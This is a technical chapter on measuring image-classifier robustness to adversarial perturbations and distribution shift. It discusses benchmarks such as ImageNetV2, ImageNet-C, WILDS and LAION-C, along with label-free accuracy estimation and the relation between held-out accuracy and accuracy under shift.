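The network that scores higher on the usual l-infinity test can be the worse choice by this standard. On 100 ImageNet classes, a network trained with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 scored 82.6 against l-infinity attacks, and one trained with an l2 budget of about 4.7 scored 72.9. But the l2 network had higher held-out accuracy (82.3% vs. 79.8%) and a higher mean score on the six unfamiliar attacks (46.8 vs. 42.2). Unless the threat model specifies small l-infinity changes, the l2 network is the better choice.

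A slightly altered version of a familiar attack can defeat networks that resist the original. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, computed an ordinary FGSM change and transformed it slightly before adding it to the image. Networks rated robust to AutoAttack withstood plain FGSM but were vulnerable to this variant. The meaning of such a result depends on the size of the transformed change. Sliding a pattern sideways, for instance, only rearranges its values and leaves its l-infinity norm the same or smaller. If the change is still within the budget, the earlier adversarial accuracy was too high, and the tester should lower it. If the transformation has pushed the change over the budget, the earlier figure is still valid, and the new result belongs in a separate row for a different threat model.

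Zimmerli and colleagues set no perturbation budget. They tested 36 networks on images altered with coloured geometric patterns, inserted objects and other visible changes, all made without using any knowledge of the network. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of originally correct images that the network gets wrong after the change. If a classifier has 90% held-out accuracy and 45% accuracy under attack, the attack success rate is 50%, so the success rate is easy to confuse with accuracy under attack. Averaged over all the changes, the success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in network size and by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger networks also tend to have more training data, so the trends overlap. The best network, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3%. Nobody searched for the worst pattern for each network,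 so a determined attacker would succeed more often than these figures suggest.

Six volunteers, choosing among ten classes, could still identify the objects in more than 93% of the pictures at every pattern strength. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images with such patterns. This protected it against patterns with new shapes but not against patterns with new colours. A developer who adds an attack to the training set should therefore expect protection against close relatives of that attack, and the tester should vary each property of the attack separately to find where the protection stops.

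## Measuring accuracy under distribution shift

A tester can get shifted images by collecting new photographs, altering existing ones with software, or generating them with an AI model. New photographs give the most direct evidence about real conditions, but several things usually change at once, so it is hard to tell why accuracy fell. Software can change one property by a known amount and keep the original labels, though the result may not look like anything a camera would produce. An image generator can add realistic snow or fog at any strength, but it sometimes changes the object too.

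### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether classifiers keep their accuracy on new images collected in the same way as the old ones. They took photographs from Flickr, ImageNet's main source, that users had uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then saw grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. The grids included some of ImageNet's validation images, so the researchers could measure this frequency for both old and new images. For each class, they chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, which produced a set of 10,000 images called ImageNetV2.

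Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original validation images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could explain only about one point. Years of tuning on the same validation images were another suspect, but then the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than older ones. That left some difference between the images themselves. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same candidates, changing only the rule for choosing among them:

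| Rule for choosing images | Mean selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets had correct labels, yet the choice of rule moved average accuracy by 14 points.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching itself was biased. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency. Most Flickr candidates were less clear than ImageNet's images, so those with high estimates had often got them by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop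 remained unexplained.

Most of the drop therefore seems to come from images that are also less clear to people. That makes ImageNetV2 weaker evidence of a flaw in the classifiers, but the drop still matters to someone deploying one, because the camera feed in a clinic or a car will include unclear images too.

### Photographs from other settings and sites

ObjectNet was designed to differ more from ImageNet. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), Mechanical Turk workers took its 50,000 photographs with a phone app, varying the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. The best models of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) traced part of this drop to clutter. Cropping each photograph to the object raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points with one set of code and by 20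 to 30 with another, though a gap to ImageNet remained. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Testers should therefore use the kind of image the classifier will receive in use, which is a crop if another program finds the object first and the whole scene otherwise.

ImageNet-R tests classifiers on a change of style. It contains 30,000 renditions, such as drawings and paintings, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's workers were told to leave such images out. For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), the researchers searched Flickr for phrases like "lighthouse cartoon" and had workers keep the pictures that showed the class. They left out classes that people would confuse, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, because a cartoon may not preserve the details that separate them.

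ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each of 81,413 photographs. They discarded a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925. They then limited how often each kind of confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 of these by hand. The full set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2% of them right. Ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more right on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and the researchers estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right.

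The 2% doesn't estimate accuracy in any real setting, because the filter had already removed 89% of the dragonflies. The set also isn't a fair way to compare networks, because ResNet-50 fails on it by design, and a network that makes similar mistakes will do worse than one that makes different mistakes. Likewise, if a company builds a test set from its current classifier's errors, almost any replacement will look like an improvement. Such a set is better for finding out what goes wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through the images and found that classifiers associated feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels.

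*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets, is the main public resource for testing classifiers on real changes of location. Its iWildCam dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras that are absent from the training data. Camelyon17 has 455,954 small patches of tissue slides from five hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth the tuning images, and the fifth the final test images. In a third dataset, of satellite images, every region appears in both the training and test data, and the main score is accuracy in the worst region. In one example from the paper, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

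In the Camelyon17 split used by *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the gap between held-out and shifted accuracy combines the effect of a new hospital with the effect of new slides. The 302,436 training patches and the 33,560 held-out patches come from the same 30 slides, while the shifted test uses ten slides from another hospital. Some of the gap would probably appear on new slides from the training hospitals. To separate the two effects, a tester needs a third score on slides that come from the training hospitals but supplied no training patches.

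Koh and colleagues also chose the WILDS datasets because accuracy drops under their shifts. They describe others that they left out because the shift reduced accuracy very little, including one of driving scenes from different locations. WILDS is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often accuracy drops at a new site.

### Artificial corruptions

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. They fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as fog and frost) and digital changes (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Each comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of the validation set. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. For classifier f and corruption c, with E as the top-1 error at severity s, the corruption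 error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^f .$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose a classifier's errors on fog are 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75%, and AlexNet's are 55, 62, 70, 78 and 85%. Dividing the sum of the classifier's errors by the sum of AlexNet's gives a corruption error of 275/350, or 79%. This score may reflect better accuracy on all images rather than greater robustness to fog, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images from every term. If the clean errors are 20% for the classifier and 43.5% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is 175/132.5, or 132%. The classifier is more accurate than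 AlexNet in fog, but its accuracy drops more from clean images to foggy ones. Real networks show a similar pattern. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, yet by the relative measure networks did not become more robust between AlexNet and ResNet.

An mCE is comparable only with others computed in the same way. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and it specifies which AlexNet figures it used. The original ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so someone who recreates the noise without compression is running a different test. Reporting the plain average error as well helps, because it needs no baseline.

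Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They provide four extra corruptions, one for each group, which a developer could use for tuning instead.

Results on artificial corruptions only sometimes carry over to real images. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training with artificial blur improved accuracy on real blurry photographs. They also cite networks that are robust to corruptions but not to a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard benchmark but consistently reduced performance on real satellite images. A corruption test is most useful when the tester expects that defect and can compare the artificial version with a few real examples.

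### Sudden failures between severities

The mCE sums errors over five severities, so it can hide a sharp drop in accuracy at one of them. A classifier with accuracies of 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70% from the lowest severity to the highest has the same average as one with 95, 95, 95, 95 and 20%. The second would be the better choice for a site that never reaches the top severity, but it would misclassify 80% of images at that severity.

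Such collapses do occur. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained networks only on clean digits and the mildest noise, then picked the three networks of each type that did best at step 4. The table gives their average accuracy in percent:

| Network and training method | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
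|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

Spectral decoupling penalises large output scores during training. At step 4 the two kinds of ResNet-50 look equally good, but two steps later they are more than 20 points apart. These are simple images with one type of noise, and the order of two models doesn't always change so much. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) tested noise, blur and masking beyond the levels used in training, and its model stayed ahead of an ordinary one throughout. Testers can't know in advance which pattern a classifier will follow, so they should report a separate score for each severity and include at least one level beyond the worst they expect in use.

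### Generated images

Snow can dust an object or bury it, and photographs of every stage in between are hard to collect. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, produce them with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. For each class and each shift they train a small add-on to the generator's parameters θ, and a scale s controls how much of it to apply:

$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{add-on}} .$$

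The add-on stays off during the first quarter of generation, when the layout of the picture forms, so raising the scale s adds snow to more or less the same scene. The scale is continuous, so a tester can look for each image's failure point, the smallest s at which the classifier gets it wrong. The published set covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, eight of style and six of weather, with five severities of each.

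Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers, and the ranking sometimes depended on the severity of the shift. For example, a standard vision transformer started ahead of the other designs but fell behind some of them as the painting style grew stronger. Failures built up gradually with snow, but with the cartoon style many occurred at once, at a scale of around 1.5. They suggest that classifiers may be predicting "comic book", an ImageNet class. If so, some of these errors are a problem with the labels, because a cartoon of a dog could reasonably be labelled as either a dog or a comic book.

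A strong shift can also distort the object so much that it no longer belongs to its class. Earlier work removed such images by using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to check each image against its class name. Dünkel and colleagues combine four checks, two that compare the image with a text and two that compare it with its unshifted version, and remove an image if at least two checks flag it. On images that people had labelled, the CLIP filter caught 90% of the bad images and the new filter caught 88%, but the CLIP filter also removed 36% of the good images, compared with 12% for the new one.

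If 100 of 1,000 generated images were bad, either filter would leave 10 or 12 of them, but the CLIP filter would keep only 576 of the 900 good images, while the new filter would keep 792. The difference matters because the good images that a filter discards tend to be the hard ones. In the researchers' comparison, ResNet-50 appeared more robust on CLIP-filtered images than on images that people had checked. About 1% of the images in the final set still don't show their class.

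Generated images differ from photographs even before anyone adds a shift. ResNet-50 classified 74% of unshifted generated images correctly after the researchers tuned the generator to imitate ImageNet, and 68% without that tuning. The fair baseline for measuring a drop is therefore accuracy on unshifted generated images, not on ImageNet. Dünkel and colleagues also warn that the generator has its own biases, so adding snow may change other things in the image as well.

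Varying one condition at a time helps with diagnosis, but it can make real conditions look too easy, because shifts often occur together. Snow, for example, often comes with poor light and a wet lens. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets and found that several shifts together usually hurt performance more than one alone. The effects did not simply add up, and when one shift was much harder than the rest, it accounted for most of the loss. A tester with a limited budget could therefore find the hardest single shift first, then test it in the combinations that occur where the classifier will be used.

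### Training data that already contain the shift

ImageNet contains few images with fog or pixelation, so ImageNet-C presents new conditions to a classifier trained only on ImageNet. These conditions are no longer new for models trained on vast collections of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION, and easily found pictures with the same defects as in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the model was trained on similar images.

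LAION-C uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The others add glitches, geometric shapes, stickers or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five severities, and the images fall into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". The researchers measured novelty with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two image collections as a neural network represents them. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that the distortions are rare, though an average distance between collections can't rule out that a particular distortion occurs in the training data.

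Scores for the 58 models tested had mostly levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. Among nine models trained on LAION, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common test sets for distribution shift.

To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify, Li, Klein and colleagues trained one large model on the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The experiment also shows how much prior exposure to a distortion can inflate a score under shift, and that held-out accuracy does not reveal this inflation.

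Nineteen people classified the same kinds of images in 11,400 laboratory trials, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models roughly matched the best people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and were far ahead on the other three distortions. People still beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been well ahead on distorted images. The comparison takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people for each distortion, which favours the models because there are more of them, but this is unlikely to explain the widest gaps. Models and people also tended to fail on different images, so a model that matches human accuracy may still make mistakes that a person would not expect.

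If a model's training data are unknown, a good score on a public test set for distribution shift shows that the model can handle the conditions in that set, but not that it can handle new ones. That may be enough if the site's only problem is ordinary blur, and it then doesn't matter whether the model learned about blur from the web. To test the model on unfamiliar conditions, the tester needs images that can't have been in the training data. Photographs taken at the site after the model's release are the safest choice, and a distortion that the tester has just written and kept private is easy to add. LAION-C has been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on it.

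Testers can also measure shift against human answers, which doesn't require access to the training data. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) proposes a human-centred scale of shift and applies it to 31 models, using 14 sets of distorted images that people had classified in controlled experiments. A tester can use such a scale to find out how hard an image is for people, but not whether the model's training data included the distortion.

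### Building a test set at the deployment site

A small set of labelled images from the place of use avoids most of these problems. The company in the earlier example, which plans to put its skin-lesion classifier in thirty clinics, could build one as follows:

1. List the clinics with their cameras, and draw the test clinics at random. Clinics that volunteer may well have better equipment or more time than the rest.
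2. Set these clinics aside before anyone trains or tunes on their images. If the company needs local images to choose a referral threshold, it should take them from another clinic, as Camelyon17 does with its fourth hospital.
3. Save every file for several weeks exactly as the classifier receives it, including those it rejects. Then draw patients at random, and keep all the images of one patient together.
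4. Add extra cancers if the random draw contains too few, and report cancers and harmless lesions separately.
5. Label each lesion from the best evidence available, such as a biopsy or a later check-up. Where doctors have to judge from the image, two should do so independently, without seeing the classifier's answer, and a third should settle disagreements.
6. Mix in some of the old held-out images without telling the doctors which they are, as Recht and colleagues did with their workers. If the doctors disagree with the old labels too, the two sets follow different labelling standards, and part of any drop comes from that.
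7. Keep the difficult images, count those that the doctors could not settle, and compute a score for each clinic.

The extra cancers in step 4 change the overall accuracy, so cancers and harmless lesions need separate accuracy figures. A classifier that is right on 95% of harmless lesions and 80% of cancers has an overall accuracy of 87.5% on a set that is half cancers, but 94.7% in a clinic where 2% of lesions are cancers.

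Holding out whole clinics matters more than any other step. If the company pooled the images and split them at random, every clinic in the test would also have supplied training images, and the classifier could still raise its score by relying on signs of a clinic's lamp or camera. For the same reason, two hundred images from each of five new clinics make a much better test than a thousand from one.

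A company with only a few sites can train several times, each time leaving out a different site and testing on that site. The scores measure the training procedure rather than the network the company will release, and D'Amour's experiments showed how much networks from the same procedure can differ under shift. The released network still needs a test at a site not used in its training.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

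Labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. One method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the held-out images to set a confidence threshold. If held-out accuracy is 90%, the threshold is the confidence level that 90% of the classifier's answers on those images exceed. If only 75% of its answers on the new images exceed that threshold, ATC predicts an accuracy of 75%. Another method uses how often different models agree on the new images.

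Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. They call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7.

| Test set | ATC | Agreement between models | Effective methods, out of ten |
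|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods work best on artificial corruptions, which are also what most earlier studies used to test them. On the new hospital in Camelyon17, the model with the best agreement score would probably have been one of the less accurate ones. A method can rank models perfectly and still overestimate the accuracy of each by 20 points, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are close to the true figures.

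Shortcuts are a likely reason for the worst failures. On celebrity photographs where gender was the shortcut for blond hair, ordinary networks tended to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence will count those answers as correct. Any method of this type will also miss a change in the labels alone, because the estimate depends on the images, which stay the same.

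Label-free estimates still help the company decide where to spend money on labels. If the classifier's confidence drops at one clinic, the company should label images from that clinic first. If confidence doesn't drop anywhere, the company still has to label a random sample, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be confident even when it is wrong.

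## When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

For many shifts, classifiers with higher held-out accuracy also tend to have higher accuracy under shift. The pattern is so regular that researchers call it "accuracy on the line". A developer who could rely on it to pick the classifier that will do best in the place of use would need far fewer labelled images from there.

### The case for relying on held-out accuracy

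The main evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, by John Miller and colleagues. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers, and tested each on held-out and shifted images. They then plotted each model as a point, with held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy under shift on the vertical axis.

On ordinary axes the points form a curve, partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore rescale both axes with the probit, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which spreads out the scores near the top. On this scale a straight line fits well:

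$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under shift}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy}) + b .$$

R² measures how well the line fits. It is the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that the line accounts for. A perfect fit has an R² of 1.

| Trained on | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 0.991 | 949 |
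| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects (YCB), to estimate their pose | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New wildlife cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam alone | New wildlife cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

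Models also moved along the same line when Miller and colleagues varied the size of the network, its regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting), the length of training or the share of CIFAR-10 used for training. They conjecture that for some shifts, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under shift to within one percentage point for every model trained in the ordinary way on the original data. If so, developers facing such a shift can choose the best model by its held-out accuracy.

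They also list exceptions. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this spread. On CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44 when random noise was added independently to each pixel of the test images. The trend was also weaker on a version of iWildCam that split the training and held-out photographs differently.

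### Why a line can appear

A simple model shows how such a line could arise. Suppose the images of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. At the new site, the distance between the centres of the clouds is multiplied by α and their spread by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. Miller and colleagues prove that for any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

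$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under shift}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy}),$$

with an error that shrinks like 1/√d. If the centres move to 70% of their old distance and the spread stays the same, the slope is 0.7. A classifier with 97.7% held-out accuracy then falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. Both lose accuracy, but they keep their order.

The proof assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. An attacker who knows the classifier violates this assumption, as does a shift that removes a shortcut some classifiers rely on more than others. Pretraining on other images can also raise accuracy under shift above the line if those images contain information about the new conditions.

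The shape of the clouds also matters. Neighbouring pixels in real images vary together, which stretches the cloud in some directions, and independent noise changes that shape. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports the model for that one corruption, but it doesn't explain why fog gives a good linear fit or why Camelyon17 doesn't.

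### Ranking models and predicting their accuracy

If accuracy under shift rises in a perfect line with held-out accuracy, models keep their ranking, but the line can lie far below the diagonal on which the two accuracies are equal. On ImageNetV2, the linear fit has an R² of 0.996 even though accuracy drops by 11 to 14 points. Held-out scores are enough to predict which model will do better on ImageNetV2, but predicting how well it will do also requires the line's slope and offset, which have to be estimated using labelled images from the new source.

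The position of the line depends partly on how the models were trained. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained models, without further training, on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test sets. The models' accuracies fell on a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the original and rebuilt sets but still below it. So part of the usual drop seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new images being harder for current models.

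Held-out accuracy is much less reliable even for ranking similar models under shift than one would expect from an R² near 1. Suppose each model's accuracy under shift equals its held-out accuracy minus ten points, plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the models' held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, R² is 0.99. If that standard deviation is half a point, R² is 0.10, although the relation is the same. A model that leads by five points on the held-out test is also better under shift about 99% of the time, but a model that leads by one point is better only 68% of the time.

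This largely reconciles the line with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, whose copies of one network had nearly equal held-out accuracy but widely varying accuracy on corrupted images. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing shifts in how labels are distributed across data sources, similarly reports that worst-group accuracy on held-out data did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy under shift across five runs with different random seeds. Five runs of one method are too few to reject a trend across different methods, but developers often choose among candidates that are just as close together.

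### Effective robustness

If better held-out accuracy brings better accuracy under shift anyway, a new training method may look robust merely because it produces a more accurate model. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced, removes this advantage:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy under shift} - \text{accuracy predicted by the line}.$$

The line comes from ordinary models trained on the same data. In the following example it uses the logit, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is very similar to the probit and easier to compute:

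$$\text{logit}(\text{accuracy under shift}) = \text{logit}(\text{held-out accuracy}) - 0.6 .$$

Subtracting 0.6 from the logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.6), or 0.549. Model A has a held-out accuracy of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The line predicts odds of about 2.2 to 1 under shift, which is an accuracy of 68.7%. If the model scores 74%, its effective robustness is 5.3 points. Model B has a held-out accuracy of 88%, so the line predicts 80.1% under shift. If it scores 80%, it has almost no effective robustness.

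| Model | Held-out (%) | Predicted under shift (%) | Observed under shift (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 68.7 | 74 | 5.3 |
| B | 88 | 80.1 | 80 | −0.1 |
| B, with half its answers replaced by random guesses | 49 | 34.5 | 45 | 10.5 |

B is the better choice for deployment if all errors are equally serious, because it classifies six more images in every hundred correctly at the new site. A is more interesting for research. Its training method raised accuracy at the new site above what its held-out accuracy would predict, and another team might be able to combine the method with a stronger network.

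The last row shows why effective robustness alone is not enough to choose a classifier. Miller and colleagues note that mixing a model's answers with random guesses can move it above the line. With ten classes, guessing on half the images pulls both accuracies towards 10% and narrows the gap between them. The resulting classifier is useless, even though it has twice the effective robustness of A.

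Large effective robustness was hard to achieve by training on the original data alone. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which many methods meant to improve robustness did no better than ordinary training on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the satellite images. They consider pretraining on other data more promising, but its effect varies. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images but followed a different line for wildlife camera images.

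Some of the variation in accuracy under shift that held-out accuracy doesn't explain may be predictable without shifted images. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a score that compares how much a model's outputs differ within "stable" pairs of inputs with how much they differ within random pairs. With held-out accuracy controlled for, the score's correlation with accuracy under shift was 0.935 on ObjectNet and 0.662 on ImageNet-C. Such a score could help people choose between models with similar held-out accuracy.

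### Inverse correlations and how model selection hides them

A negative correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift would be worse for a developer than no correlation, because choosing the model with the best held-out score would tend to pick the worst one for the new site. Early studies found almost no such cases. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that those studies had often discarded the models that would have revealed a negative correlation.

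They started with ten networks that the creators of WILDS had trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 classifiers. In nearly every group that shared a starting network, varying the number of epochs produced a pattern in which higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. However, the differences in held-out accuracy were small, and some of the patterns were visible only on enlarged graphs.

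To cover a wider range, the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. The falling pattern then became obvious, often after a rising one. In those cases, training first improved both accuracies and later improved one while lowering the other.

Suppose a network has held-out accuracies of 93, 95 and 96% after three, six and ten epochs, and accuracies of 78, 75 and 71% at a new hospital. Researchers who keep only the version with the best held-out score record one point, 96% and 71%. If they do the same for other networks, the points form a narrow vertical strip, with similar held-out accuracy and no visible tradeoff. Teney and colleagues reproduced this effect with their own classifiers by keeping only those trained for ten epochs and pooling all the starting networks.

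The researchers found that held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift were inversely correlated on four of five further datasets. These included a collection of paper abstracts from different years and Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which the land and water backgrounds swap between two kinds of bird from training to test. Waterbirds was designed so that classifiers relying on the background do badly, so an inverse correlation there is no surprise. The researchers say it is difficult to estimate how common the pattern is, and its frequency in these five datasets is not an estimate of its frequency in real deployments. But the result shows that developers can't assume accuracy under shift will rise with held-out accuracy on a new task.

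The tradeoff isn't fixed for a given dataset, either. Teney and colleagues note that on Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task beat the best figures in their own study for both held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift. Their evidence applies most directly to deciding when to stop training. A developer can save the network after several different epochs and compare the saved versions on a few hundred labelled images from another site, which takes much less work than training new networks.

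### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

Wrong labels in the training data can make accuracy under shift fall as held-out accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, first showed this with coloured handwritten digits. They trained a small network to decide whether a digit was less than five, which the digit's colour partly predicted. They changed some of the training labels at random and trained the network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. With few wrong training labels, held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift rose together, but with many, one rose as the other fell.

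They repeated the experiment on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the class. They corrupted labels with probability 0.5 for the noisy version, and trained more than 400 models in all.

| Training labels | Do the models fit every training label? | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Rising |
| Noisy | Yes | Falling |
| Noisy | No | Rising, but weaker than with clean labels |

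A network can't learn a wrong label from an image's visible content, because similar images have the correct label. To fit the wrong label anyway, it has to use details unrelated to the class, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. The effects of these features can largely cancel out on held-out images, but many of the features may change together at a new site and push the score towards the wrong class.

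Their theorem describes this for a linear classifier. Let k be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift moves these features against the classifier by a weighted average of at least γ, with a random spread of σ, and the highest score of any image is C. If C is less than τγk, a correctly classified image of the positive class becomes an error with a probability of at least

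$$1-e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

An image might have a score of 2, where any score above zero gives the right answer. Each nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves it in the harmful direction by a normally distributed amount with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If the classifier uses ten such features, they lower the score by about 1, and the classifier gets the image wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If it uses 40, they lower the score by about 4, and the theorem guarantees an error at least 99.3% of the time.

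Collecting more images doesn't necessarily improve accuracy under shift. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger training set contains more of them, so a network that fits them all may need more nuisance features. In experiments with artificial data and a linear classifier, a larger training set always raised held-out accuracy, but when some labels were wrong, it lowered accuracy under shift.

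The satellite experiment shows that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common, because it corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, which is far more error than most developers would tolerate. The most useful result in practice is in the third row of the table, where stopping training early, using stronger regularisation or choosing a narrower network kept the relation positive. A developer with doubtful labels therefore has reason to be suspicious of a network with 100% training accuracy, even if it has the best held-out score.

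### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a shortcut

The choice of test sets could also explain why accuracy under shift so often rises with held-out accuracy. A shifted test set can reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut no longer works well on the new images.

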